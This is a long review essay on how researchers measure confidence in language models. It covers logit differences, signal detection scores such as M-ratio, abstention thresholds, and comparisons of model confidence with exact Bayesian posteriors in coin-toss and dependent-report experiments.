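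Researchers could check this account by blurring the noise patches in the contrast task, where they already know Δ. If the model uses visible blur, its scores on errors should rise as the image becomes clearer, even when the difference in contrast stays the same. If the scores don't rise, something else must explain why error scores don't fall in CLEVR, and it becomes more plausible that the logit difference is a heuristic score in complex tasks.

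The theory is testable. In the simple tasks, the logit difference could easily have failed to predict correctness at fixed strength, but it succeeded for every model the researchers analysed. A stricter test would estimate the noise from the model's choices, as Sanders and colleagues did with people, and use it to predict the whole curve for correct trials and for errors in advance, not only whether each one rises or falls. That would leave less room to explain away a failure afterwards.

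### Abstaining below 60%

There was already some reason to think that a model's behaviour depends on the evidence its logit difference may measure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding this pattern to the model's activity while it answered made it abstain less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

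In the newer study, Qwen first answered the contrast questions. The researchers then showed it the same image and question, along with its answer, and let it either give that answer to the user or abstain. In the prompt, they told it to abstain if it did not think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, and added that abstaining would disappoint the user.

Qwen abstained on 87.7% of the trials. It was right on 99.95% of the trials where it kept its answer, compared with 92.2% before it had the option to abstain. The logit difference from the first stage predicted abstention better than the contrast of the patches did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796), and Qwen abstained more often when the logit difference was smaller, even among images of similar difficulty. The paper's abstract describes the abstentions as "near-optimal".

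That description fits the order in which Qwen gave up answers, but not the number it gave up. Its original answers on the abstained trials were 91.2% correct, far above the 60% in the instruction. Only 7.8% of all first-stage answers were wrong. A group of answers with less than a 60% chance of being right must contain more than 40% errors, so a model that followed the instruction would have abstained on at most 19.5% of the trials (7.8% divided by 40%), even if those trials included every error. At least three quarters of Qwen's abstentions were therefore unnecessary.

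In signal detection terms, Qwen had useful sensitivity to its own errors but a badly placed criterion. The choice of prompt wording also suggests that the criterion was misplaced. Kumaran and colleagues chose 60% by trial and error, because the model nearly always answered when the wording was more permissive and nearly always abstained when it was stricter. The 60% figure produced a mixture of answers and abstentions, but nothing in the results suggests that Qwen treated it as a probability.

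Even the match between Qwen's abstentions and its logit differences is slightly less impressive than it looks. Kumaran and colleagues compared Qwen's decisions with an ideal rule that abstains on the trials with the smallest logit differences, and found that the two agreed on 91.6% of trials. But two unrelated policies that each abstained 87.7% of the time would agree on 78.4% of trials by chance. The ideal rule would also have raised accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, but accuracy was already 99.95%, so that was the most it could gain. The link between logit difference and abstention among trials of similar difficulty is better evidence. Someone deploying the model would do better to set the cut-off directly on the logit difference, using trials with known answers, than to rely on a percentage in the prompt.

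### Scores and statements

Kumaran and colleagues make a good case that these models' output scores carry a graded signal of evidence strength, at least for simple comparisons. The signatures they used cannot show whether the signal also adjusts for how reliable the evidence is, as a true probability would. The study also measured only logits and did not test stated confidence, which is a larger gap for anyone deciding whether to trust a model that says it is 80% sure.

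The people who listened to clicks reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, so the folded-X appeared in their stated confidence. The logit difference is more like the activity of the rats' neurons, a signal that researchers can measure inside the observer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may involve a further evaluation of the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examine whether it reflects more than token probabilities, and Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it has more to do with the model's commitment to its answer than with whether the answer is right. The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would show the models the same noise patches and circles, ask for a percentage confidence after each answer, and plot it separately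 for correct trials and errors.

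## The case for signal detection theory as a scoring method only

Kumaran and colleagues treat the logit difference as a measure of the evidence inside the model. Servajean and Servajean use the same theory but assume much less. They call their approach "strictly instrumental and outcome-oriented" and take no position on whether a language model monitors itself or only imitates people who do. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know whether its confidence ratings predict its mistakes, and they can check this with just a table of answers, ratings and outcomes.

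Signal detection scoring is useful even without a theory of how the model works. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an outside tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it most of the time. The accuracy figures don't show that a developer would need to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

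In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a starker case when four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could tell them apart fairly well but had a badly placed criterion. GPT-5.4-mini had an area of 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance, so moving its criterion would not have helped.

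### Why better models look better at judging themselves

The main argument for this view is that type 2 AUROC, the usual score for self-evaluation, also rises with ability at the task. As the task gets easier, the evidence behind correct answers gets stronger, while mistakes still come mostly from weak evidence. Confidence that simply follows the strength of the evidence then separates correct answers from mistakes better, which raises the score.

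Steyvers and Peters describe most measures of discrimination as "contaminated" by accuracy for this reason. They point to a study by Cash and colleagues, which found that people and language models had similar type 2 AUROCs but did not control for how well each group did the task. If the task was easier for one group, similar scores could hide a difference in how well the groups judge their own answers.

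Meta-d′ also rises as the task gets easier, because an ideal observer's meta-d′ equals its d′. Only the M-ratio corrects for this. Steyvers and Peters are therefore too generous in exempting meta-d′ from this criticism.

### Nine tests of three models

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The researchers put each sentence in a new conversation and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They used 20,000 sentences per model for the sentiment task, where d′ was above 3 and mistakes were rare, and 10,000 for each of the other two.

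| Model and task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, deleted word | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, deleted word | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
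| Mistral, sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, deleted word | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Across the nine rows, the rank correlation with d′ is 0.9 for type 2 AUROC and 0.45 for M-ratio. The second is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine points. The difference is clearest for DeepSeek, whose M-ratio is about 0.7 on both the sentiment and deleted-word tasks, although its AUROC suggests that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well on the first and barely at all on the second. Mistral's M-ratio, however, falls from task to task, so even the corrected score is not a fixed trait of a model.

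With samples this large, trivial differences become statistically significant. GPT-5's AUROC on the sentiment task was 0.02 higher than Mistral's, which is probably not due to chance but is too small to justify choosing one model over the other. The researchers therefore set a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. It runs from −0.05 to 0.05 for AUROC and for the logarithm of M-ratio, and from −0.1 to 0.1 for d′ and c. They count a difference as practically significant only if its whole 95% interval lies outside the region, and as negligible if the whole interval lies inside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

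Their example of a reversed ranking compares DeepSeek on sentiment with Mistral on speech and writing. DeepSeek's ratings were only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.25, which is 31% below DeepSeek's actual d′. For Mistral, the gap was 23%.

The example is weaker than it looks. If the published intervals are treated as independent, the two M-ratios differ by 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, plus or minus about 0.09. This range excludes zero but overlaps the region of practical equivalence, so the reversal would be inconclusive under the researchers' own rule. The general argument doesn't depend on the example, because the correlation of 0.9 shows the same problem.

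Not everyone needs M-ratio's correction for task performance. A person deciding which answers to double-check wants ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the reason, and DeepSeek's ratings did this better on the easier task. M-ratio is more useful to a developer deciding whether to improve the model's self-evaluation or its ability at the task.

### An earlier attempt at the same correction

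In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a ratio very like M-ratio for language models. They turned eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from SAT mathematics to business ethics, into two-choice questions by pairing the correct option with each wrong one, in both orders.

The result depended heavily on how they obtained the confidence. GPT-4 averaged 0.36 when they simply asked for it, 0.56 when the prompt also asked for several candidate answers, and 0.72 when they measured agreement between repeated answers. The corresponding figures were 0.32, 0.53 and 0.60 for GPT-3.5, and 0.25, 0.33 and 0.38 for LLaMA2-70B. A ratio of this kind therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence.

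Wang and colleagues argue that their ratio removes the effect of task ability because it hardly changes between datasets. For GPT-3.5, its standard deviation across the eight datasets was under 1% of its mean, compared with 29% or more for AUROC. This stability is hard to believe. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each M-ratio, and their 95% intervals still extended about 4% or more on either side. Sampling error alone should have made Wang and colleagues' eight ratios vary by more than 1%. Something in the fitting procedure may be keeping the estimates nearly constant, and the figures deserve caution until someone reproduces them.

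### Warnings about risk

Servajean and Servajean's experiment with risk warnings shows how far a prompt can move the criterion. GPT-5's criterion differed by 1.6 to 2.2 units between the two opposite warnings, depending on the task, and the shift always made the model more reluctant to give the risky answer. DeepSeek's criterion moved by 0.2 to 0.7 units and Mistral's by 0.4 to 0.6, and in a few cases a warning had no detectable effect.

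These are large changes in behaviour. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's c rose from −1.21 to 1.00. If its d′ had stayed at 2.3, its false-alarm rate would have dropped from 52% to 2%, and its hit rate from 99% to 56%. An ideal observer who meets both kinds of sentence equally often, and for whom a false alarm is k times as bad as a miss, sets c at ln(k)/d′. A c of 1.00 therefore means that GPT-5 acted as if a false alarm were about ten times as bad as a miss. The warnings described the risk in words, not numbers, so there is no way to tell whether ten was the right ratio.

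Laubrock's main experiments make it possible to check the size of the models' shifts. The prompts stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and six open-weight models were tested before and after post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds of an AI text from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The models moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Before post-training, their average shifts were 6% to 51% of that value, and afterwards five of the six overshot it by factors of 1.3 to 3.9.

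d′ changed clearly in four of the 27 comparisons between prompts. The largest change was the 41% difference in GPT-5's d′ on the deleted-word task. Two others were also in GPT-5, whose criterion moved furthest, and the fourth was a 13% change in DeepSeek. Laubrock saw a similar side effect from changing the stated share of AI texts, which moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, with a reliable change in d′ in 28 of 72 comparisons. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that sampling temperature also changes d′ as well as the criterion.

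The calculated d′ can change even if the warning left GPT-5's ability unchanged. If the evidence varies more for one kind of sentence than for the other, the usual formula gives a different d′ at each criterion. With a z-ROC slope of 0.7, for example, a move that changes z(false alarm rate) by 2 changes the calculated d′ by 0.6, even though the model separates the sentences as well as before. The three prompts already supply three points on each ROC curve, so the researchers could check for unequal variance without new data. Using signal detection theory only as a scoring method therefore still requires assumptions about the evidence, because d′ separates ability from policy only if the assumed distributions are roughly right.

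### How well M-ratio removes task ability

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people doing two-choice tasks. From the hardest condition to the easiest, type 2 AUROC rose by 2.3 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.5, while M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, fell by 0.2. Dividing by d′ therefore removes most of the dependence on task ability but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ works less well, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) had also found.

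M-ratio also depends a little on how freely people use high ratings. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to imitate more confident participants, M-ratio rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and type 2 AUROC by 0.5, although *The future of metacognition research* describes type 2 AUROC as independent of this bias. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect but M-ratio remains a good default.

Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, because M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is near zero. All nine rows of the table meet this standard. Rahnev also recommends using a single level of difficulty where possible, because mixing levels inflates M-ratio. In the tests of language models, some sentences are plainly positive and others are ambiguous. Servajean and Servajean did not control for this difference, so the M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may be too high. Like Fleming and Lau, Rahnev warns that an M-ratio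 below 1 can have several causes.

### Why a good M-ratio does not show scaling

None of the three tasks varied evidence strength in known steps, so the results cannot show whether confidence rises by the right amount when the evidence improves. Meta-d′, like type 2 AUROC, also ignores the size of the ratings. The M-ratio would be the same whether the five points on the scale stood for confidence levels from 60% to 100% or from 50% to 55%.

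Experiments with graded evidence show that good sensitivity and poor scaling can occur together. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a certain tool would be wise in a situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. The models' answers depended on the sign of this score, not its size. Their rate of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and no model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Yet the models' sensitivity on this test predicted their d′ on three of four other benchmarks. The experiment measured answers, not confidence, and only an adverb such as "slightly" or "dangerously" indicated how bad the situation was, so more finely graded evidence might produce a more graded response.

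By contrast, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the forced-choice questions of a 135-trial diagnostic test in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). Type 2 AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones, but the model's stated confidence still varied with the level of evidence. As models improve, perfect scores will become more common on tests of fixed difficulty, and graded evidence will become more useful because researchers can use it to study confidence even when every answer is right.

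### Newer models

The three models in Servajean and Servajean's study date from 2025. Researchers have tested newer models, but mostly with uncorrected AUROC. The largest such collection, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), covers 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model answered up to 1,500 four-option questions and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Type 2 AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

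M-ratio is designed for two-choice tasks, and Cacioli's earlier work on trivia questions treats it as undefined for open-ended answers. The *Atlas* instead separates self-evaluation from ability by checking how a newer model answers the questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower, so most of the improvement came from making fewer confident mistakes. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model corrected only 35% of the confident mistakes, but its confidence on the rest fell by 7.9 points, which suggests better self-evaluation.

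Selecting questions on which the older model was unusually confident could by itself make the newer model look more cautious. But confidence did not fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 under the same selection, so this effect probably explains little of the 7.9 points.

The *Atlas* also limits the argument that better performance brings a higher AUROC. Across its six subject areas, average accuracy and average AUROC had a weak negative correlation (−0.31), and within individual models the two were almost unrelated. The argument assumes that mistakes come from weak evidence, but a model that has learned something false may have strong evidence for a wrong answer, so a subject full of common misconceptions could combine high accuracy with a low AUROC. The correction for d′ is best justified in tasks like Servajean and Servajean's, where the sentence contains everything needed for the answer.

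## The case for comparing confidence with a calculated probability

Some researchers argue that a model's confidence should rise by the right amount as the evidence gets stronger. To calculate that amount, they write problems in which they control how the evidence is generated. Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior, the probability of each answer given everything in the prompt, and they compare this posterior with the model's stated confidence.

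People often misjudge how confident the evidence should make them. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, found that people's confidence follows the strength of evidence more than its weight. They define strength as how extreme the evidence looks, such as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The weight of that evidence depends on the number of tosses.

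Suppose someone has loaded a coin so that it lands on one side 60% of the time, and you have to work out which side. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen tosses also put heads three ahead, so the probability is again 77%. Someone who judges by the share of heads, which is 100% in the first case and 59% in the second, will be more confident after three tosses than after seventeen, so their confidence must be wrong in at least one case.

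Griffin and Tversky used this habit to explain why people are overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others, according to *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001). If every trial had the same number of tosses, a psychometric function would not reveal the habit, because confidence would rise smoothly with the share of heads, as it should.

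### Probability or raw evidence

The four signatures that Kumaran and colleagues found in output scores have the same blind spot. Suppose again that the internal evidence is d = Δ + ε, but let the noise ε have a standard deviation of σ, which the observer knows. If all evidence strengths over a wide range are equally common, the probability of being right is

Φ(|d|/σ)

As long as σ stays the same, this probability puts trials in the same order as |d| does, so an observer who reports the probability and one who reports |d| will both show all four signatures. The two reports rank trials differently only when σ changes, because the same |d| then gives a different probability of being right. If |d| is 1, that probability is 84% when σ is 1, but only 69% when σ is 2.

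The table shows the average over many trials for three combinations of evidence strength and noise.

| Evidence strength Δ | Noise σ | Proportion correct | Average raw evidence | Average probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 1.17 | 82% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 1.79 | 77% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 2.33 | 82% |

When the noise doubles and Δ stays at 1, accuracy drops but the average raw evidence goes up, because noise makes extreme values more common. An observer who reported raw evidence would become more confident just as the evidence became less trustworthy. Doubling Δ as well brings accuracy back to 84%. The calculated probability is then the same as it was at the start, while the raw evidence is twice as large. So the experiment that separates the two accounts needs at least two levels of reliability, and the observer has to be able to tell which level applies. The most useful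 comparison is between trials that differ in reliability but have equal accuracy. (The 77% in the middle row exceeds the accuracy for the same reason that average confidence should be 75% when the evidence favours neither answer.)

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, set the same requirement for experiments on people. They write that the experimenter must vary the reliability of the stimulus as well as its value to test whether observers take their own uncertainty into account from trial to trial. They also judge that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues, in which volunteers compared streams of clicks, could not determine whether confidence is Bayesian.

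Adler and Ma's results suggest that people's confidence may come from heuristics. They cite similar evidence from Aitchison and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, but note that those stimuli covered only a small region in which rival models may make nearly the same predictions. A good heuristic can be very hard to distinguish from the exact calculation. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, a simplified formula fitted to simulated decisions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true probability of being correct. A language model whose confidence departs from the exact posterior is therefore not necessarily worse than a person at judging how likely it is to be correct.

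Kumaran and colleagues' picture tasks did not vary reliability in this way. Researchers could adapt them by making the irrelevant variation larger in half of the images and marking those images with a visible cue. The test is easier with text, because a prompt can state the amount and reliability of the evidence. Two studies from November 2026 did this, one by varying the number of coin tosses and the other by varying how much reports depend on one another.

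### What 64 coin tosses are worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much weight a language model gives to the evidence it already has by testing how much new evidence changes its prediction. Whether a coin has landed heads once in two tosses or 32 times in 64, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads, but a few more tosses should change that prediction much less after 64 tosses than after two.

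The researchers told nine open models that a coin had an unknown but fixed chance of heads, and gave them a set of tosses. They then added m new tosses and fitted the models' predictions with the equation

prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads among the old tosses and κ the share among the new ones. The slope a is how much the old tosses still affect the prediction, and S is how much the new ones do. The weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses, is

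w = m × a / S

An ideal observer who starts out treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely predicts heads with a probability of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the denominator is 82, so a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. This gives w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses. If 32 of the old tosses were heads, 12 heads among the new 16 would raise the prediction from 50% to 55%, and 4 heads would lower it to 45%. An observer who treated the 64 old tosses as if there were only 20 would predict 61% or 39% instead. Its a would be 20/38 and its S 16/38, so its w would be 20.

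Because w is a ratio, a model that shrank all its predictions halfway towards 50% would halve both a and S and leave w unchanged. The strength of the observer's initial assumptions about the coin also cancels out. A wrong value of w therefore means that the model has misjudged how much the old evidence counts relative to the new, not just that it avoids extreme numbers.

Li and colleagues presented the 64 old tosses either as a list of every outcome in order or as a count of heads and tails. Both formats contain the same evidence about the coin. The researchers also asked two questions, one about the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and one about the probability of heads on the next toss. The answers should be the same apart from scale. The table shows how many tosses the old evidence counted for in each case, where the correct figure is always 64.

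| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
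| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A record counted for 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary for 9 to 151. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models were not more accurate. The models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were wrong by an average factor of 2.1, and the three with more than 100 billion by a factor of 2.5.

The prompt stated that the coin's chance of heads was fixed, so the low figures for records are hard to defend on the grounds that chances often drift in real life and recent tosses deserve extra attention. Drift would also give no reason to treat a summary of 64 tosses as 151. The errors go in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. Li and colleagues picked out records and summaries that had led a model to almost the same next-toss prediction, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In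 four models, the prediction based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record, but in Qwen3.8-27B the prediction based on the record moved 2.5 times as far.

The three smallest models also took the share of heads from the summary and largely ignored the number of tosses, which resembles the habit Griffin and Tversky described in people. When the number of tosses in the summary rose eightfold, from 8 to 64, the summary's weight in these models rose by a factor of 3.5 at most, and in some cases it fell. Larger models did respond to the number, but Qwen3.8-27B responded too strongly. When asked about the next 100 tosses, it gave the 64-toss summary 15 times the weight of the 8-toss summary.

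These figures all come from predictions that the models stated as numbers. Li and colleagues also measured the output probabilities of "H" and "T" when a model simply continued the sequence of tosses. By this measure, a record of 64 tosses carried the weight of 17 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, about 6 in Qwen3-8B and 21 in Qwen3.8-27B. This shows that an output score can change in the direction the evidence supports but by the wrong amount. It does not refute Kumaran and colleagues, because the probability of the next toss is different from a logit difference between two answers to a question.

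### Writing out the counts

The errors nearly vanished when models reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues tested this on three of the nine models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. When they answered directly, these models treated a record of 64 tosses as if it contained 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary as if it covered 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, they treated both as if they contained 58 to 67.

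In their written reasoning, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a single proportion from the total in 94% to 99% of cases with new tosses. They were less reliable at counting. With a record of 64 tosses, the final answer matched the true total in only 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% when they were given a summary. When a miscount would change the answer, Qwen3.8-27B followed its written count in 179 of 183 cases. So the models gave the right weight to the number they had written, even when that number was wrong.

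Li and colleagues conclude that these models work out each prediction afresh from whatever text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence behind it. The weight therefore depends on what they recover from that text. An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B supports this. When the researchers stopped the later stages of the computation from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses, the record kept 34% of its influence on the current prediction and 29% of its weight. If the model had stored the weight separately, more of it might have survived.

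A second experiment gives a more mixed result. The researchers altered the models' internal activity so that they predicted the next toss as if the record contained more heads, or fewer, than it did. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, sixteen new tosses erased most of the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. The theory predicts this, because the models had no earlier text from which to recover the altered prediction. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the altered prediction persisted at least as well as a natural one. Most of this model's layers carry a summary state forward instead of accessing all the earlier text, so it may retain more than the theory allows. It is the only model of its kind in the experiment, and other differences could be responsible.

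The leading commercial models did much better than the open ones. Without a separate reasoning step, GPT-6 Sol treated a record of 64 tosses as if it contained 67 or 72, depending on the question, and a summary as if it described 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon's equivalent figures were 58 to 64 tosses with reasoning switched off, although it still reasoned a little on 5% of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, treated the evidence as 66 tosses in every case. These figures come from ordinary replies, a format in which the open model Qwen3-235B ranged from 16 to 103. The finding that size does not help therefore applies only to the nine open models, and GPT-6 Sol's result for records suggests that visible reasoning is not always necessary. It is unclear why the commercial models did better, since nobody outside the companies can inspect them.

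### Reports that share a source

The number of items is a poor measure of the strength of evidence when the items depend on one another. Three newspapers that repeat one agency's story provide little more evidence than the agency does. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the correct discount for this dependence is known exactly. The test also separates probability from raw evidence, because the same reports justify different levels of confidence depending on how closely they are linked.

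In each problem, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, and two sources each produce three reports about it. Each source forms a reading of the state, which is right with probability a. Each of its reports then gives the opposite of that reading with probability e and otherwise repeats it. The researchers chose a and e so that any single report was right 65% of the time. They varied the dependence δ, the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right, using the values 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. At 0, a source's reports err independently, and at 1 they always agree.

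Suppose all three reports from one source say 1, and both states were equally likely beforehand. Summing over the source's two possible readings gives

P(three 1s if the state is 1) = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

P(three 1s if the state is 0) = ae³ + (1 − a)(1 − e)³

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the two probabilities are 0.387 and 0.135. The odds are about 2.9 to 1, and the exact posterior is 74%. The second report is worth 53% of an independent report, and the third is worth only 18%. The same calculation gives a posterior of 86.5% at δ = 0, 69% at δ = 0.6 and 65% at δ = 1, where the second and third reports add nothing to the first.

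If a source's reports split two to one, the dependence doesn't change the odds. A factor of e(1 − e) cancels, leaving 0.65/0.35, the same odds as from a single report. So to get the right answers, a model has to discount reports from a shared source when they agree but not when they disagree.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to four commercial models and asked for the probability that the state was 1. The prompt described the whole process and gave all the numbers. They counted an answer as a match if it was within 0.001 of the exact posterior. With no special instructions about dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the posterior in 2,974 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched it in 1,114, or 37%. GPT-6 Luna matched it in 599 of its 2,972 valid answers, or 20%, and more than half the time it repeated the prior probability given in the prompt.

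The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed. The table shows the confidence these weights imply when both states start out equally likely. The figures for Haiku and Luna are approximate because the weighting formula did not fit those models' answers closely.

| Dependence δ | Exact posterior | Opus and Sol | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
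| 0 | 86.5% | 86% | 92% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 74% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 69% | 79% | 62% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 86% | 52% |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreement at every level of dependence, especially when the reports were effectively copies, while Luna gave it too little. The root-mean-square error relative to the exact posterior was 12 to 18 percentage points for Haiku and 17 to 28 for Luna, depending on δ. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, overweighted agreement even more than Haiku. At full dependence, where the correct probability is 65%, their weights imply about 89% for Qwen and 97% for Gemma.

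The gap between the commercial models shouldn't be attributed to size alone, because Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off. Haiku could still write some working in its reply, which seems to have helped. When the researchers later reran it on a subset of 998 problems and told it not to show any reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15 and its exact matches fell from 375 to 75. The second run also took place at a different time, but a drop that large fits what Li and colleagues found when models wrote out the counts.

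A known posterior also makes scoring far more efficient. If the exact posterior is b and the model reports q, its expected Brier score is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part is uncertainty that not even an ideal observer could remove, and the second is the model's own error. If the evidence justifies 65%, a model that reports 65% has an expected score of 0.228, and one that reports 86.5% has 0.274. Using only real outcomes, a researcher would need nearly 80 trials before this gap reached twice its standard error, but a researcher who knows b can calculate the error from a single answer.

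Comparing the models' answers with the calculated probability also showed that a common remedy for double counting can do harm. In another version of the test, Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when δ is 1, but at δ = 0 it throws away good evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their typical error at δ = 0 rose from almost zero to 21 percentage points. Haiku also did worse at δ = 0 and 0.3, but it did better at 0.6 and 1, where its overcounting had been the bigger problem. A check only of whether the models obeyed would have rated Opus and Sol the most successful.

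### Confidence or arithmetic

The obvious objection is that a model given every parameter is doing a mathematics exercise. Opus and Sol may have derived the formula for the posterior and put the numbers in. When a user asks for a diagnosis or the date of a battle, the prompt does not include figures such as 65% accuracy for the model's memory or a correlation of 0.3. A model could therefore do the exercise very well and still be unable to judge how reliable its own answers are.

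The results give this objection some support. A match to within 0.001 in nearly 3,000 cases looks much more like calculation than a feeling of certainty. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models' written reasoning includes the arithmetic, along with its mistakes.

Shao and colleagues reply that they disclosed the parameters on purpose. A model can misjudge how reliable its sources are, or it can know their reliability and still combine the evidence badly. Disclosing the parameters leaves only the second error possible. Engineers similarly use simulations, where they know the truth and the amount of noise, to test software that combines sensor readings.

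The researchers also ran a version that withheld a, e and δ. The prompt still gave the 65% reliability, but described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. On 998 problems where Opus and Sol had both matched the exact posterior before, Opus now matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Even these figures overstate how well the models did, because in 276 of the problems the reports cancelled out and the right answer was just the starting probability. Both models presumably still got those right, which leaves 43 other matches for Opus and 159 for Sol.

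However, exact matches are too strict a standard here, because nobody could derive the exact posterior from the word "moderate". The average weights are more informative. For three agreeing reports with "moderate" dependence, they imply a confidence of about 76% for Opus and 74% for Sol, compared with 74% from the full calculation. With "high" dependence, they imply 70% and 68%, compared with 69%. Both models therefore discounted agreement by roughly the right amount without being given the numbers, while Haiku hardly distinguished the two levels. So Opus and Sol have some ability to weigh dependent evidence beyond plugging supplied numbers into a formula, though they may have guessed plausible numbers and then calculated.

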